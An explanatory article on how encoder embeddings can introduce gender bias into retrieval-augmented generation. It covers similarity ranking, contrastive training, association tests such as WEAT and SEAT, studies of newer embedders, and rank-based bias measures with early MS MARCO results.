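# Gender bias in retrieval-augmented generation that relies on encoder embeddings

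## How an encoder decides what a RAG system reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, called the generator, which writes the answer. The documents come from a collection called the corpus, which might be Wikipedia, a company's files or a set of medical papers. The generator uses both the fetched text and what it learned in training, so an operator can keep the system current by updating the corpus without changing the model.

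Something has to choose the documents. In many RAG systems an embedder does this: a model, usually much smaller than the generator, that turns any text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. The system fetches the documents whose embeddings lie closest to the question's. (Writers on the subject use "encoder" both for any embedder and, more narrowly, for models in the family of BERT, which Google released in 2018.)

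An encoder may treat equally relevant texts about women and men differently. The system may then retrieve documents about one gender more often than the other. Changing "he" to "she" in a question may reorder the results, or questions about women may retrieve worse documents than questions about men. These are all forms of gender bias in retrieval, and each may or may not affect the answer.

### From question to answer

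Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into passages, partly because embedders accept only so much text at once. Early BERT-type encoders typically take up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The embedder then converts each passage into a vector, and an index stores the vectors. Because each vector is computed before the question arrives, it cannot depend on the question, and it already includes whatever the embedder has registered about the passage, including the gender of the person in it.

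The same embedder converts the question, and the system compares the question's vector **q** with each stored vector **d**, most often by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the formula reduces to its top line, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which a small embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text, scales them to length 1 and passes them to FAISS, a widely used vector search library.

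The system ranks the passages by similarity and keeps the k highest, called the top-k. It puts these in a prompt with the question, and the generator writes its answer from that prompt. The order of the top-k can matter, since a generator may rely more on some positions in the prompt than on others. The cutoff has a sharper effect, because a tiny difference in similarity can determine whether a passage is in the prompt at all.

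### A worked example

Suppose someone asks "Who was an influential astronomer?", and the corpus holds two biographies that answer the question equally well, one of a man and one of a woman. In this example, each embedding has three invented numbers: one for the topic, one for gender (positive for male) and one for everything else. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

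| Text | Topic | Gender | Other content | Similarity to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0 | |
| Biography of a man | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.804 |
| Biography of a woman | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.59 | 0.794 |

Each vector has length 1, up to rounding, so the man's biography scores 0.999 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.804, and the woman's scores 0.999 × 0.80 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.794. The entire gap of 0.01 comes from the gender column. If k is 1, the generator receives only the man's biography.

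The question contains no gendered word. Its 0.05 represents an embedder that places "astronomer" slightly on the male side, and if that value were 0, the biographies would tie. A small difference in topic match can also outweigh the effect. If the woman's biography had matched the topic at 0.82 instead of 0.80, it would have scored 0.814 and ranked first. With k at 2, the system would retrieve both biographies. A small gender component therefore matters when documents have nearly equal scores close to the cutoff. How often this happens with real questions depends on the corpus and on how open the questions are. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose open questions, such as a request for a famous record-breaking athlete, where a woman or a man can be a correct answer. A question with only one right answer leaves much less room for gender to affect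 the result. On open questions, no single choice is an error, so the skew is visible only when the system favors the same gender across many questions.

### How a BERT-type encoder makes one vector

BERT learned from text with some of the words hidden, by predicting them from the words on both sides. Given a passage of n tokens, it produces n vectors, each of which reflects the whole passage. Retrieval needs a single vector, so a pooling step combines them:

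$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \mathbf{x}_i$$

CLS pooling gives all the weight to a special marker at the start of the text, called CLS, while mean pooling gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n. Neither method filters out gender. If a biography repeats "she" in every sentence, mean pooling includes those pronouns directly in the average. Under CLS pooling, they can still affect the marker's vector, because that vector draws on every token.

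BERT's vectors are not much good for search as they come. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025) puts this down to BERT's training, of which only a small fraction deals with whole sentences. The remedy is contrastive training. The trainer takes a text x (say, a question), a text y⁺ that belongs with it (a passage that answers it) and a number N of texts y⁻ that do not, and adjusts the model to reduce the InfoNCE loss:

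$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here s is the similarity, usually the cosine, and τ is the temperature, a constant that sets how heavily small differences count. The loss falls as the matching pair moves together and the mismatched pairs move apart. Most mismatched pairs don't have to be collected separately, because the passages paired with the other questions in a batch serve as wrong answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the E5 family of embedders was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. Training usually has two stages, the first on huge, noisy sets of pairs (web page titles with their text, forum posts with their comments) and the second on smaller, cleaner sets.

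This loss does not penalize the model for using gender. Any pattern that helps separate right passages from wrong ones lowers the loss. If the passages that answer questions about nursing mostly say "she", then moving "nurse" closer to "she" is an easy way to lower it. Gender associations could arise or persist this way, but this does not establish how large they are in any actual embedder.

### BM25 and cross-encoders

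A system that ranks documents by the similarity of their embeddings to the question's is a dense retriever. The older alternative, still common, is BM25, which uses no embeddings and no neural network. It adds up a score for each question word t that occurs in the document d:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}|d|}\right)}$$

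IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, f(t,d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and |d|/avg|d| is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant k₁, which is unrelated to the k in top-k, controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop raising the score, and b controls how much a document's length lowers it.

BM25 has no learned link between "nurse" and "she", so a passage's pronouns don't raise its score for a question about nurses. It can still return mostly passages about men if the corpus has more of them, or if they are shorter or repeat the question's words more often. It also treats "actor" and "actress" as different words. BM25 is a useful control because any skew that appears under it can be explained without an embedder.

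A cross-encoder takes the question and document together as a single input, whereas a dense retriever encodes them separately and compares them only through one similarity score. In a cross-encoder, each word of the question can interact with each word of the document, and the model outputs one score for the pair. This tends to be more accurate but much slower, because the model must run again for every pair. Systems therefore use cross-encoders to rerank a short list that a faster method has already retrieved. A reranker can move the woman's biography up from second place, but only if the first stage retrieved it, and the reranker may have gender associations of its own. Some developers also train embedders to imitate a cross-encoder's scores, which could pass those associations on to the embedder.

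### Embedders in use in 2026

The most popular embedders and the best-scoring ones are different models. On July 9, 2026, the most downloaded model of any kind on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads in the previous 30 days, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. It is a compressed BERT-type encoder with about 22 million parameters and is several years old. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports about 1.55 billion downloads over seven months and says no model published in 2026 made the top 25. Downloads count file requests, many from automated software, so they only loosely indicate how many questions a model handles, but they suggest that a great many systems run on small, old encoders. Other BERT-type families in regular use include E5, BGE and GTE.

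The models that lead the benchmarks are larger, and many started as decoders, which are GPT-type language models trained to predict the next word. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) drew its models from the leading entries of MTEB, a standard set of embedding tests. They included Qwen3 Embedding 8B and Linq Embed Mistral, which both started as decoders; one BERT-type encoder, Multilingual E5 Large Instruct; and commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Voyage. Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that NVIDIA's Nemotron family led RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, at the end of November 2026. Outsiders can only partly inspect such models. Xie (2026) points out in *OpenEmbed* that the big laboratories do not release the full data and code from the last phase of training for their leading multimodal embedders (which handle images as well as text),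 even when they release the weights.

A decoder normally lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Only the last token then reflects the whole text, so developers commonly use its vector as the embedding. Some instead switch the model to two-way attention, as in BERT, before contrastive training. Decoder-derived embedders often have billions of parameters, while BERT has a few hundred million at most, and many accept inputs of tens of thousands of tokens.

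The better scores of decoder-based embedders seem to come mostly from their earlier training, not the decoder design. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, trained encoders and decoders of equal size from scratch on the same data, in Japanese and English, then gave both the same contrastive training. The encoders scored higher on average in every setting. With 1 billion parameters in English, the encoder scored 54.77 and the decoder 52.93. A ready-made decoder already trained on about 10 trillion tokens, some 500 times as many, scored 57.56 after the same contrastive training. More training text may add gender associations, or it may add enough varied examples to dilute them, and we can't tell which from a better retrieval score. Results on a small BERT-type encoder need a separate test before they can be applied to an 8-billion-parameter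 embedder.

### Where a gender skew can enter

Kim and colleagues divide a RAG system into a corpus, an embedder and a generator, each of which can be biased. If the corpus has four biographies of men for every one of a woman, even an unbiased embedder will retrieve mostly biographies of men. The embedder may favor one gender among equally relevant passages, as in the worked example. The generator may tend to name men, or women, regardless of the passages it receives. For example, when a user asks for a famous singer, an embedder biased toward men makes a document about Michael Jackson more likely to be retrieved, while a corpus with more documents about women makes one about Whitney Houston more likely. The generator's own bias then also affects which singer it names.

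These skews are hard to tell apart from a system's results alone. The number of top-ranked documents about men depends on both the embedder and the corpus, as Kim and colleagues say of their own measure. To separate the skews, researchers need to change one part of the system and keep the others fixed, for instance by swapping the embedder while using the same corpus, or by changing only the gendered words in a passage.

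Nearly all the studies treat gender as two groups, female and male. Kim and colleagues do so for ease of analysis and to follow earlier work. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, state that their two groups are not meant as a comprehensive account of gender. Such measures leave out non-binary people. If a measure subtracts documents about men from documents about women, a document about a non-binary person counts as zero, as does a document that isn't about a person, and a system that never retrieved anything about non-binary people could still get a perfect score. Labels based on names and pronouns can also misclassify people, including trans people whose former names appear in older sources.

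### The argument from biased encoders to biased answers

The concern about embedders comes down to a short argument:

1. Encoders hold gender associations.
2. These associations change which documents rank highest.
3. Generators follow the documents they receive.
4. Therefore a biased encoder produces biased answers.

Each of the three premises has some evidence behind it, but the conclusion holds only if the effects occur together, in the same system and on the same questions. An association between single words, such as "nurse" and "she", may vanish in a 300-word passage with plenty of other content. Rankings may shift only among documents far below the cutoff, which never reach the generator. A document may change the generator's answer when the question is open, but not when the generator learned a firm answer in training. Even when all three effects occur together, if each is weak, their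 combined effect on the answer may be too small to notice.

The direction of the embedder's effect on bias in the answers is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues use the term "bias conflict" for cases in which parts of a system have opposing biases. If the generator is biased toward men and the embedder toward women, the answers can be more balanced than with a neutral embedder.

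## Gender associations in encoder embeddings

The first premise, that encoders hold gender associations, is the easiest of the three to test because it requires only an embedder and some word lists. A word or text has a gender association if its embedding is systematically closer to terms for one gender than to terms for another. Any single word will be slightly closer to "man" or "woman" by chance, so researchers average over several gendered terms and usually over several words too.

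### The association score and the effect size

Take a word w, a set A of male terms and a set B of female terms. The association score is the word's mean cosine similarity to the male terms minus its mean cosine similarity to the female terms:

$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

A positive score means the word leans male. The similarities below come from the GDELT Project's *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search*, an undated demonstration by a group that monitors world news. The demonstration doesn't name its embedder, so the numbers here only illustrate the arithmetic.

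| Word | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.702 | 0.695 | +0.007 |
| nurse | 0.625 | 0.664 | −0.039 |
| CEO | 0.659 | 0.624 | +0.035 |
| programmer | 0.630 | 0.596 | +0.034 |

"CEO" and "programmer" have similar scores here, but expanding the sets to "man", "he", "his" and "woman", "she", "her" raises the score for "CEO" to 0.048 and lowers the score for "programmer" to 0.012. The score for "programmer" drops because "her" is closer to "programmer" in this embedder than "he" or "his" is.

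The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, X and Y, and expresses the difference as an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

If X contains "CEO" and "programmer" and Y contains "doctor" and "nurse", the mean scores from the table are 0.0345 for X and −0.016 for Y, a difference of 0.0505. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.030, gives an effect size of d = 1.68. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and the maximum here is 2.

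Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so d would still be 1.68 if every score in the table were ten times smaller. A large d means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, but the similarities, which a dense retriever uses to rank documents, may still differ only slightly.

To check for chance, the test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Four target words can be divided in only six ways, so even the most extreme division has a one-in-six chance of occurring, and the 1.68 is not significant. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible divisions.

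### From word vectors to sentence encoders

Research on gender associations in embeddings began with word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a set of vectors trained on Google News. They used the difference between "she" and "he" as a gender direction and measured how far each occupation lay along it. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro" and "skipper" were at the male end. The researchers also described, but did not run, a search that raises a concern similar to the current one about RAG. A user looks for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University, and the directory pages are nearly identical apart from the students' names. If the embedding places computer science terms closer to male names, the page of a student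 named John will rank above that of a student named Mary.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of a paper that *Science* published in 2017. They modeled WEAT on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts, and ran it on word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Relative to female terms, male terms were also closer to mathematics than to the arts (1.06) and closer to science than to the arts (1.24).

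If all vectors have length 1, the association score equals the dot product of **w** with a single vector, the mean of the male terms minus the mean of the female terms. The score therefore measures gender along only one line in a space of hundreds of dimensions, as the gender direction does. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a 2020 objection that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, so a test along one line can miss much of it.

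A sentence encoder has no fixed vector for each word. To create the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), May and colleagues (2019) therefore placed the words in bland sentences such as "Here she is." and applied the same formulas to the sentence vectors. These sentences differ greatly from the passages in a RAG index.

### Nine embedding models compared

*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 and msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, a small BERT-type retriever. The study compared the similarity of nearly 60 occupations to "woman" with their similarity to "man", then repeated this with "girl" and "boy".

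Caring and domestic jobs mostly leaned female and leadership jobs mostly leaned male, with many exceptions. OpenAI's model and Meta's Llama 2 both placed "CEO" closer to the female terms. The Chinese version of BGE had "sheriff" among its most female occupations, although English job titles may be a poor test of that model. The strength of the associations varied even more. Voyage AI's model stayed within about 0.02 of zero, while msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 ranged from about 0.2 on the male side to 0.5 on the female side, with "nurse" and "housekeeper" both above 0.4.

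The results also depended on which gendered words were used. In Cohere's model, "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" were closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". Because each comparison used only one word per gender, it is hard to tell how much of a score reflects the occupation and how much reflects the gendered word. In Llama 2, the most extreme case, every occupation on the list leaned female, including "construction worker". Perhaps "woman" and "girl" are closer than "man" and "boy" to most words in that model. WEAT guards against this because it subtracts the result for one set of target words from the result for the other, which cancels any offset that applies equally to all words.

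The spread between models is also less informative than it looks, because in many encoders the vectors crowd into a narrow region and even unrelated texts have high cosines. Researchers call this anisotropy. A difference of 0.02 can therefore matter much more in a crowded space than in a spread-out one. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports an average cosine between random vectors of 0.997 in GPT-2, 0.821 in BERT, 0.386 in a contrastively trained BERT and 0.059 in the Google News word vectors.

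They then applied whitening, which shifts and rescales the vectors so that they spread evenly in all directions, and ran ten standard association tests on seven models before and after. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Among the 21 gender tests, two associations disappeared, both in the Google News vectors, and three emerged, all in BERT models. In the contrastively trained BERT, the effect size for mathematics and the arts rose from 0.47 to 1.18. An unadjusted test can therefore hide an association as well as exaggerate one. Whitening may give a better estimate of what a model has learned, but the unadjusted similarities are the relevant ones for a retrieval system that ranks by ordinary cosine, because it searches the original vectors.

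### Measurements on newer embedders

Most of the models in these comparisons are old. Most work on newer embedders comes from recruitment, where companies use them to match people with jobs.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran WEAT on two current embedders, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The targets were 40 synthetic job postings, half using "agentic" vocabulary such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half using "communal" vocabulary such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The gendered terms were eight male and eight female words, including "he", "son", "she" and "daughter". In both embedders, the agentic postings were closer to the male terms than the communal postings were, whether the input was the job title or the full description. Effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, and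 all were significant.

The result for full descriptions is more interesting than the one for titles because descriptions resemble what a RAG system stores. In the Gemma embedder, the effect fell from 1.42 for titles to 1.01 for descriptions. However, the study's design favors a large effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had a language model draft the postings around gender-coded keywords, then checked that neither set contained the other's vocabulary. The jobs also differed between the sets, with titles such as "Senior Sales Strategist" in one and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the other. Ordinary postings mix the two vocabularies and would probably separate less cleanly.

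Further training can strengthen a gender association. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) describes a model that matches jobs with skills, built from all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose encoder with 109 million parameters. Its developers ran SEAT on real job titles, comparing engineering jobs ("engine designer") with artistic ones ("sculptor"). The effect size was 1.16 in the original encoder and 1.57 in the job-matching model. On the standard test of careers and family, the effect size barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.392. The new model also compares texts token by token instead of using one vector per text, which could have affected the score, but a version that used one vector per text still scored 1.51. The training on job data therefore seems to account for most of the increase. Some of that data was synthetic, and the developers had expected it to carry implicit biases. They call the analysis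 preliminary and did not test whether the synthetic data caused the increase.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) reports less uniform results from an audit of LaBSE and multilingual E5, two families of BERT-type encoders. One of its two tests uses StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotyped and counter-stereotyped completions, and checks which completion is closer to its context. On the gender items, the average difference was 0.0017 in favor of the stereotype for LaBSE and 0.0017 against it for the E5 base model, neither distinguishable from zero. Of four further-trained versions of E5, only one significantly favored gender stereotypes, with a difference of 0.0132. The gender part of the test has only 255 sentences, so it could easily miss a small effect.

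The other test uses 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. Within each profession, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's, and treated a lower average as a sign of more bias. The E5 base model scored 0.776. A version trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, scored 0.599, and the score was lower in every profession. But when Yadav subtracted the average vector from all embeddings, or removed the directions in which they varied most, the difference between the models became unstable and sometimes reversed.

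A likely explanation is that distillation spread all the biographies further apart, including those of people of the same gender. Comparing the cross-gender average with the averages within each gender would help separate this general spread from any gender-specific effect. The same problem makes comparisons between model families unreliable. LaBSE scored only 0.383, which would make it the most biased model in the audit if the raw scores were comparable. Yadav still concludes that distillation increases bias, relying partly on the StereoSet results, but these provide weak support because they involve 24 comparisons with no correction for multiple testing.

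An earlier version of the audit's analysis treated every pair of biographies as an independent observation, with up to 290 million pairs in one profession, and found a difference of 0.0046 to be highly statistically significant. Each biography appears in thousands of those pairs, so the effective sample was far smaller. Yadav's corrected comparison treats each of the 28 professions as one observation.

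Premise 1 is therefore well supported for strongly gender-coded texts, such as those about engineering or arts jobs and advertisements with agentic or communal wording. The support is weaker for general-purpose encoders on everyday sentences.

### Whether the scores predict behavior

Two well-known findings are evidence against treating an association score as a measure of harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed debiasing word vectors by making neutral words such as "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that after such treatment the words that used to lean female still cluster together, as do those that used to lean male, so much gender structure can remain even when the score is zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described this indirect bias, finding that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football".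 In a search for receptionists, an embedder with that pattern might favor a biography that mentions softball, and tests that use "he" and "she" might not reveal it.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared association scores for word vectors, such as WEAT scores, with gender bias in systems that used those vectors for tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. They found no reliable correlation across tasks and languages. If this carries over to retrieval, WEAT scores would be a poor way to choose the least biased embedder.

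It may carry over only in part. In those tasks, another trained model uses the vectors to produce the outcome, and it can ignore or amplify whatever they contain. A dense retriever ranks directly by cosine similarity, the same quantity that WEAT uses. Ono and colleagues also cite later studies in which association scores did correlate with behavior, including retrieval, but most of those studies concern models that connect images with text, so they don't settle the question for text embedders. Measurement error might explain some of the disagreement, since a score that changes with the geometry of the embedding space will correlate less with anything else.

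In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, six chat models acted as recruiters and rated how well each job posting suited a candidate. Ratings for women averaged 6.72 out of 10 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones, while ratings for men showed no significant difference. The direction matches the WEAT results, but the embedders were not used to produce these ratings, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the embedding results indirect evidence. Similar training text could have produced both patterns.

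An association score can justify testing rankings but can't replace the test. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) tested rankings directly and found that changing the gender of a job title in the query altered the results in every model it examined.

### From an association to a ranking

The gap between association and ranking is easy to write down. For vectors of length 1, a man's biography outranks a woman's when this quantity is positive:

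$$\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{d}_{\text{man}} - \mathbf{d}_{\text{woman}})$$

The association score has the same form, with a word in place of the question and gendered terms in place of the documents. It predicts the ranking only if the two documents differ in much the same direction as the gendered terms do. Real biographies also differ in other ways, which can outweigh gender, as in the astronomer example. If all the candidate documents are about women, the system can only retrieve documents about women, whatever the association.

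GDELT's demonstration includes a small test of this step. It takes six short passages about a CEO, each in a version with male pronouns and a version with female ones, and ranks all twelve for the query "ceo". The single word "he" was closer to "CEO" than "she" was, by 0.054. The gap between the two versions of a passage was 0.010 to 0.023 and averaged 0.018, about a third of the single-word gap. The male version still ranked higher in all six pairs, and a system with k set to 3 would have retrieved only male versions. But the passages also differed from one another, and the best female version outranked three of the male ones. The test probably overstates the effect for ordinary documents and full questions, because some of the passages repeat the pronoun in nearly every clause and the query is a single word.

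### Accurate facts and unwanted inferences

Not every gender association is a mistake. Some words, such as "sister" and "queen", are gendered by definition. Other associations reflect statistics, so if "nurse" leans female, that is partly because most nurses are women. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender lean of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. For first names that both women and men use, the correlation with the share of women among people who have the name was 0.84. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that first-name embeddings in language models also follow real gender distributions.

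How often text mentions something does not reliably show how common it is. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that people write about heads more often than kidneys, though kidneys are no rarer. Writers also tend to mention what is unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". The vector for "nurse" still leaned female because embeddings draw on much more than direct word pairings, whereas a simple count of those pairs would have wrongly suggested a male association.

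An association test cannot distinguish a fact from a prejudice, because both appear as a difference between cosine similarities. In its test of text encoders, *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate content, counts any score significantly different from zero as bias. By that rule, an encoder that reproduced employment statistics perfectly would count as biased. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues instead use "bias" for any regularity that a model learns and "prejudice" for the harmful kind, and they argue that people can identify prejudice only by its consequences.

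In retrieval, a gender association is a problem when it causes a document to be ranked higher or lower than it should be. For a question about ovarian cancer, the association with female terms helps the system find the right passages. But for a question about a pioneering nurse, it is irrelevant that most nurses are women, and an encoder should not rank a man's biography below an equally good one about a woman for that reason.

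## Which gender the retrieved documents are about

The second premise of the argument is that an encoder's gender associations change which documents rank highest. The simplest check is to run questions that mention no gender and count how often the top documents are about men and how often they are about women. Bias here means that one gender appears in the results more than the other. This method works for any retriever, including BM25. The count reflects the corpus as well as the encoder, so its interpretation depends heavily on what it is compared with.

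### Rank Bias

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, introduced Rank Bias (RaB), which several later studies adapted. They use two lists of 32 words each, one male ("he", "man", "him") and one female ("she", "woman", "her"). In the yes/no version, m(d) is 1 if document d contains any male word and 0 otherwise, and f(d) is the same for female words. The Rank Bias of a query q at cutoff t is the average difference over the top t documents:

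$$\text{RaB}_t(q) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(m(d_i) - f(d_i)\big)$$

The retriever's overall score is the average over all queries. A positive score means the results lean male.

Suppose the top three documents for a query are male, male and female, in the sense that each contains words from only one list. Then RaB is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. It would also be 0.33 if the female document came first, because RaB ignores order within the cutoff. Average Rank Bias (ARaB) takes order into account by computing RaB at every cutoff from 1 to t and averaging the results:

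$$\text{ARaB}_t(q) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x(q)$$

For the list male, male, female, RaB is 1 after one document, 1 after two and 0.33 after three, so ARaB is 0.78. The other two orders give quite different values:

| Order of the three documents | RaB | ARaB |
|---|---|---|
| male, male, female | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| male, female, male | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| female, male, male | 0.33 | −0.22 |

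In the last row, ARaB leans female even though two of the three documents are male, because the first document counts toward all three averages. It gets 61% of the weight, against 28% for the second and 11% for the third. This weighting suits a person who reads from the top and soon stops. But generators differ in how much they rely on each position, so neither RaB nor ARaB is clearly better for RAG.

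Rekabsaz and Schedl also use a word-count version, in which a document's male score is the sum of the logarithms of each male word's count. Assuming natural logarithms, a passage with four uses of "he" and two of "his" would score ln 4 + ln 2 = 2.08. In the published formula, a word that occurs only once adds nothing, because log 1 is 0. The yes/no version is easier to interpret, because a RaB of 0.05 means that the share of top passages with a male word is 5 percentage points higher than the share with a female word.

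Both versions depend on the word lists. "Marie Curie discovered polonium" contains no listed word, so it counts as neutral. A passage about a man and his mother counts for both genders, which cancel out in the yes/no version. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, a 2021 follow-up, added common first names to the lists, and *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025) used large language models instead of word lists to judge the passages.

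### Embedder bias

Kim and colleagues adapted Rank Bias for RAG. Their embedder bias, E_b, looks only at the top document for each query and reverses the sign:

$$E_b = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big(f(d_1) - m(d_1)\big)$$

Here Q is the set of queries and d₁ is the top document for each query. If the top document is about a woman for 30 queries out of 100, about a man for 60 and about neither for 10, E_b is (30 − 60)/100 = −0.30. A negative E_b therefore means the results lean male, whereas a negative RaB means they lean female.

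Kim and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of word lists. They asked it two yes/no questions about each document, whether it contains any information about a female and whether it contains any about a male. A biography of a man that mentions his wife could get a yes to both and count as zero. They compared the model's labels with those of human annotators only on political documents, where the model agreed with people 60% of the time and people agreed with each other 64% of the time. Gender is probably much easier to label than political leaning, but they did not report a check of the gender labels.

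### The normalized fairness score

Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, took a different approach. They score each document for neutrality, then reward rankings that put neutral documents near the top. If a document contains m uses of male words and f uses of female words, its neutrality is:

$$\omega(d) = 1 - \frac{|m-f|}{m+f}$$

A document with six female words and four male ones scores 0.8, and a document with words for only one gender scores 0. A document with at most one gendered word counts as fully neutral and scores 1. The fairness of a ranked list is the sum of these scores, with less weight further down:

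$$\text{FaiRR} = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\omega(d_i)}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The weights for the first three positions are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Rekabsaz and colleagues normalize the score by dividing it by the best score that any reordering of the query's candidate documents could achieve. In their experiments, the candidates are BM25's top 200 passages.

A list that ranks a neutral document first, a male one second and a female one third has a FaiRR of 1. If the candidates include at least three neutral documents, the best possible FaiRR is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so the normalized score is 0.47. If the neutral document moves to second place, the normalized score falls to 0.30.

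The list from the earlier example (male, male, female) scores 0. A list of five biographies of women and five of men would also score 0, even though its RaB is 0 and most people would call it balanced. The normalized score is higher for documents without a gender lean, which suits a question such as "how important is a governor?" because a good passage need not mention anyone's gender. It is a poor fit for a corpus of biographies, since nearly every document is about one person.

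The same framework can separate the ranker's effect from that of the documents. Rekabsaz and colleagues calculate the average score a set of documents would get in random order, which depends only on the documents. The difference between a ranker's actual score and this average is the ranking's contribution.

### Early results on web search queries

Rekabsaz and Schedl applied RaB to MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with questions from Bing's search logs. They compared BM25 with six neural rankers on 1,765 queries that crowd workers had labeled non-gendered, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". Some of their results for the top ten passages are below. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how near the top the first relevant passage appears.

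| Ranker | RaB, word counts | RaB, yes/no | ARaB, word counts | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.192 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.268 |
| PACRR | 0.096 | 0.043 | 0.104 | 0.242 |
| BERT-Base | 0.096 | 0.056 | 0.102 | 0.342 |
| BERT-Large | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.353 |

Every ranker's results leaned male, and those of the neural rankers leaned further than BM25's in 92 of 96 comparisons across measures and cutoffs. These comparisons overlap heavily because they reuse the same queries and passages. BERT-Base had the highest yes/no score, but PACRR, an older neural model that uses fixed word vectors, matched it on the word-count score.

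The differences are small in practical terms. BERT-Base's yes/no score of 0.056 means that, in every ten passages, about 0.56 more contain male words than female words. For BM25, the difference is 0.4 passages. Switching from BM25 to BERT-Base therefore adds about one male-leaning passage for every six queries. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

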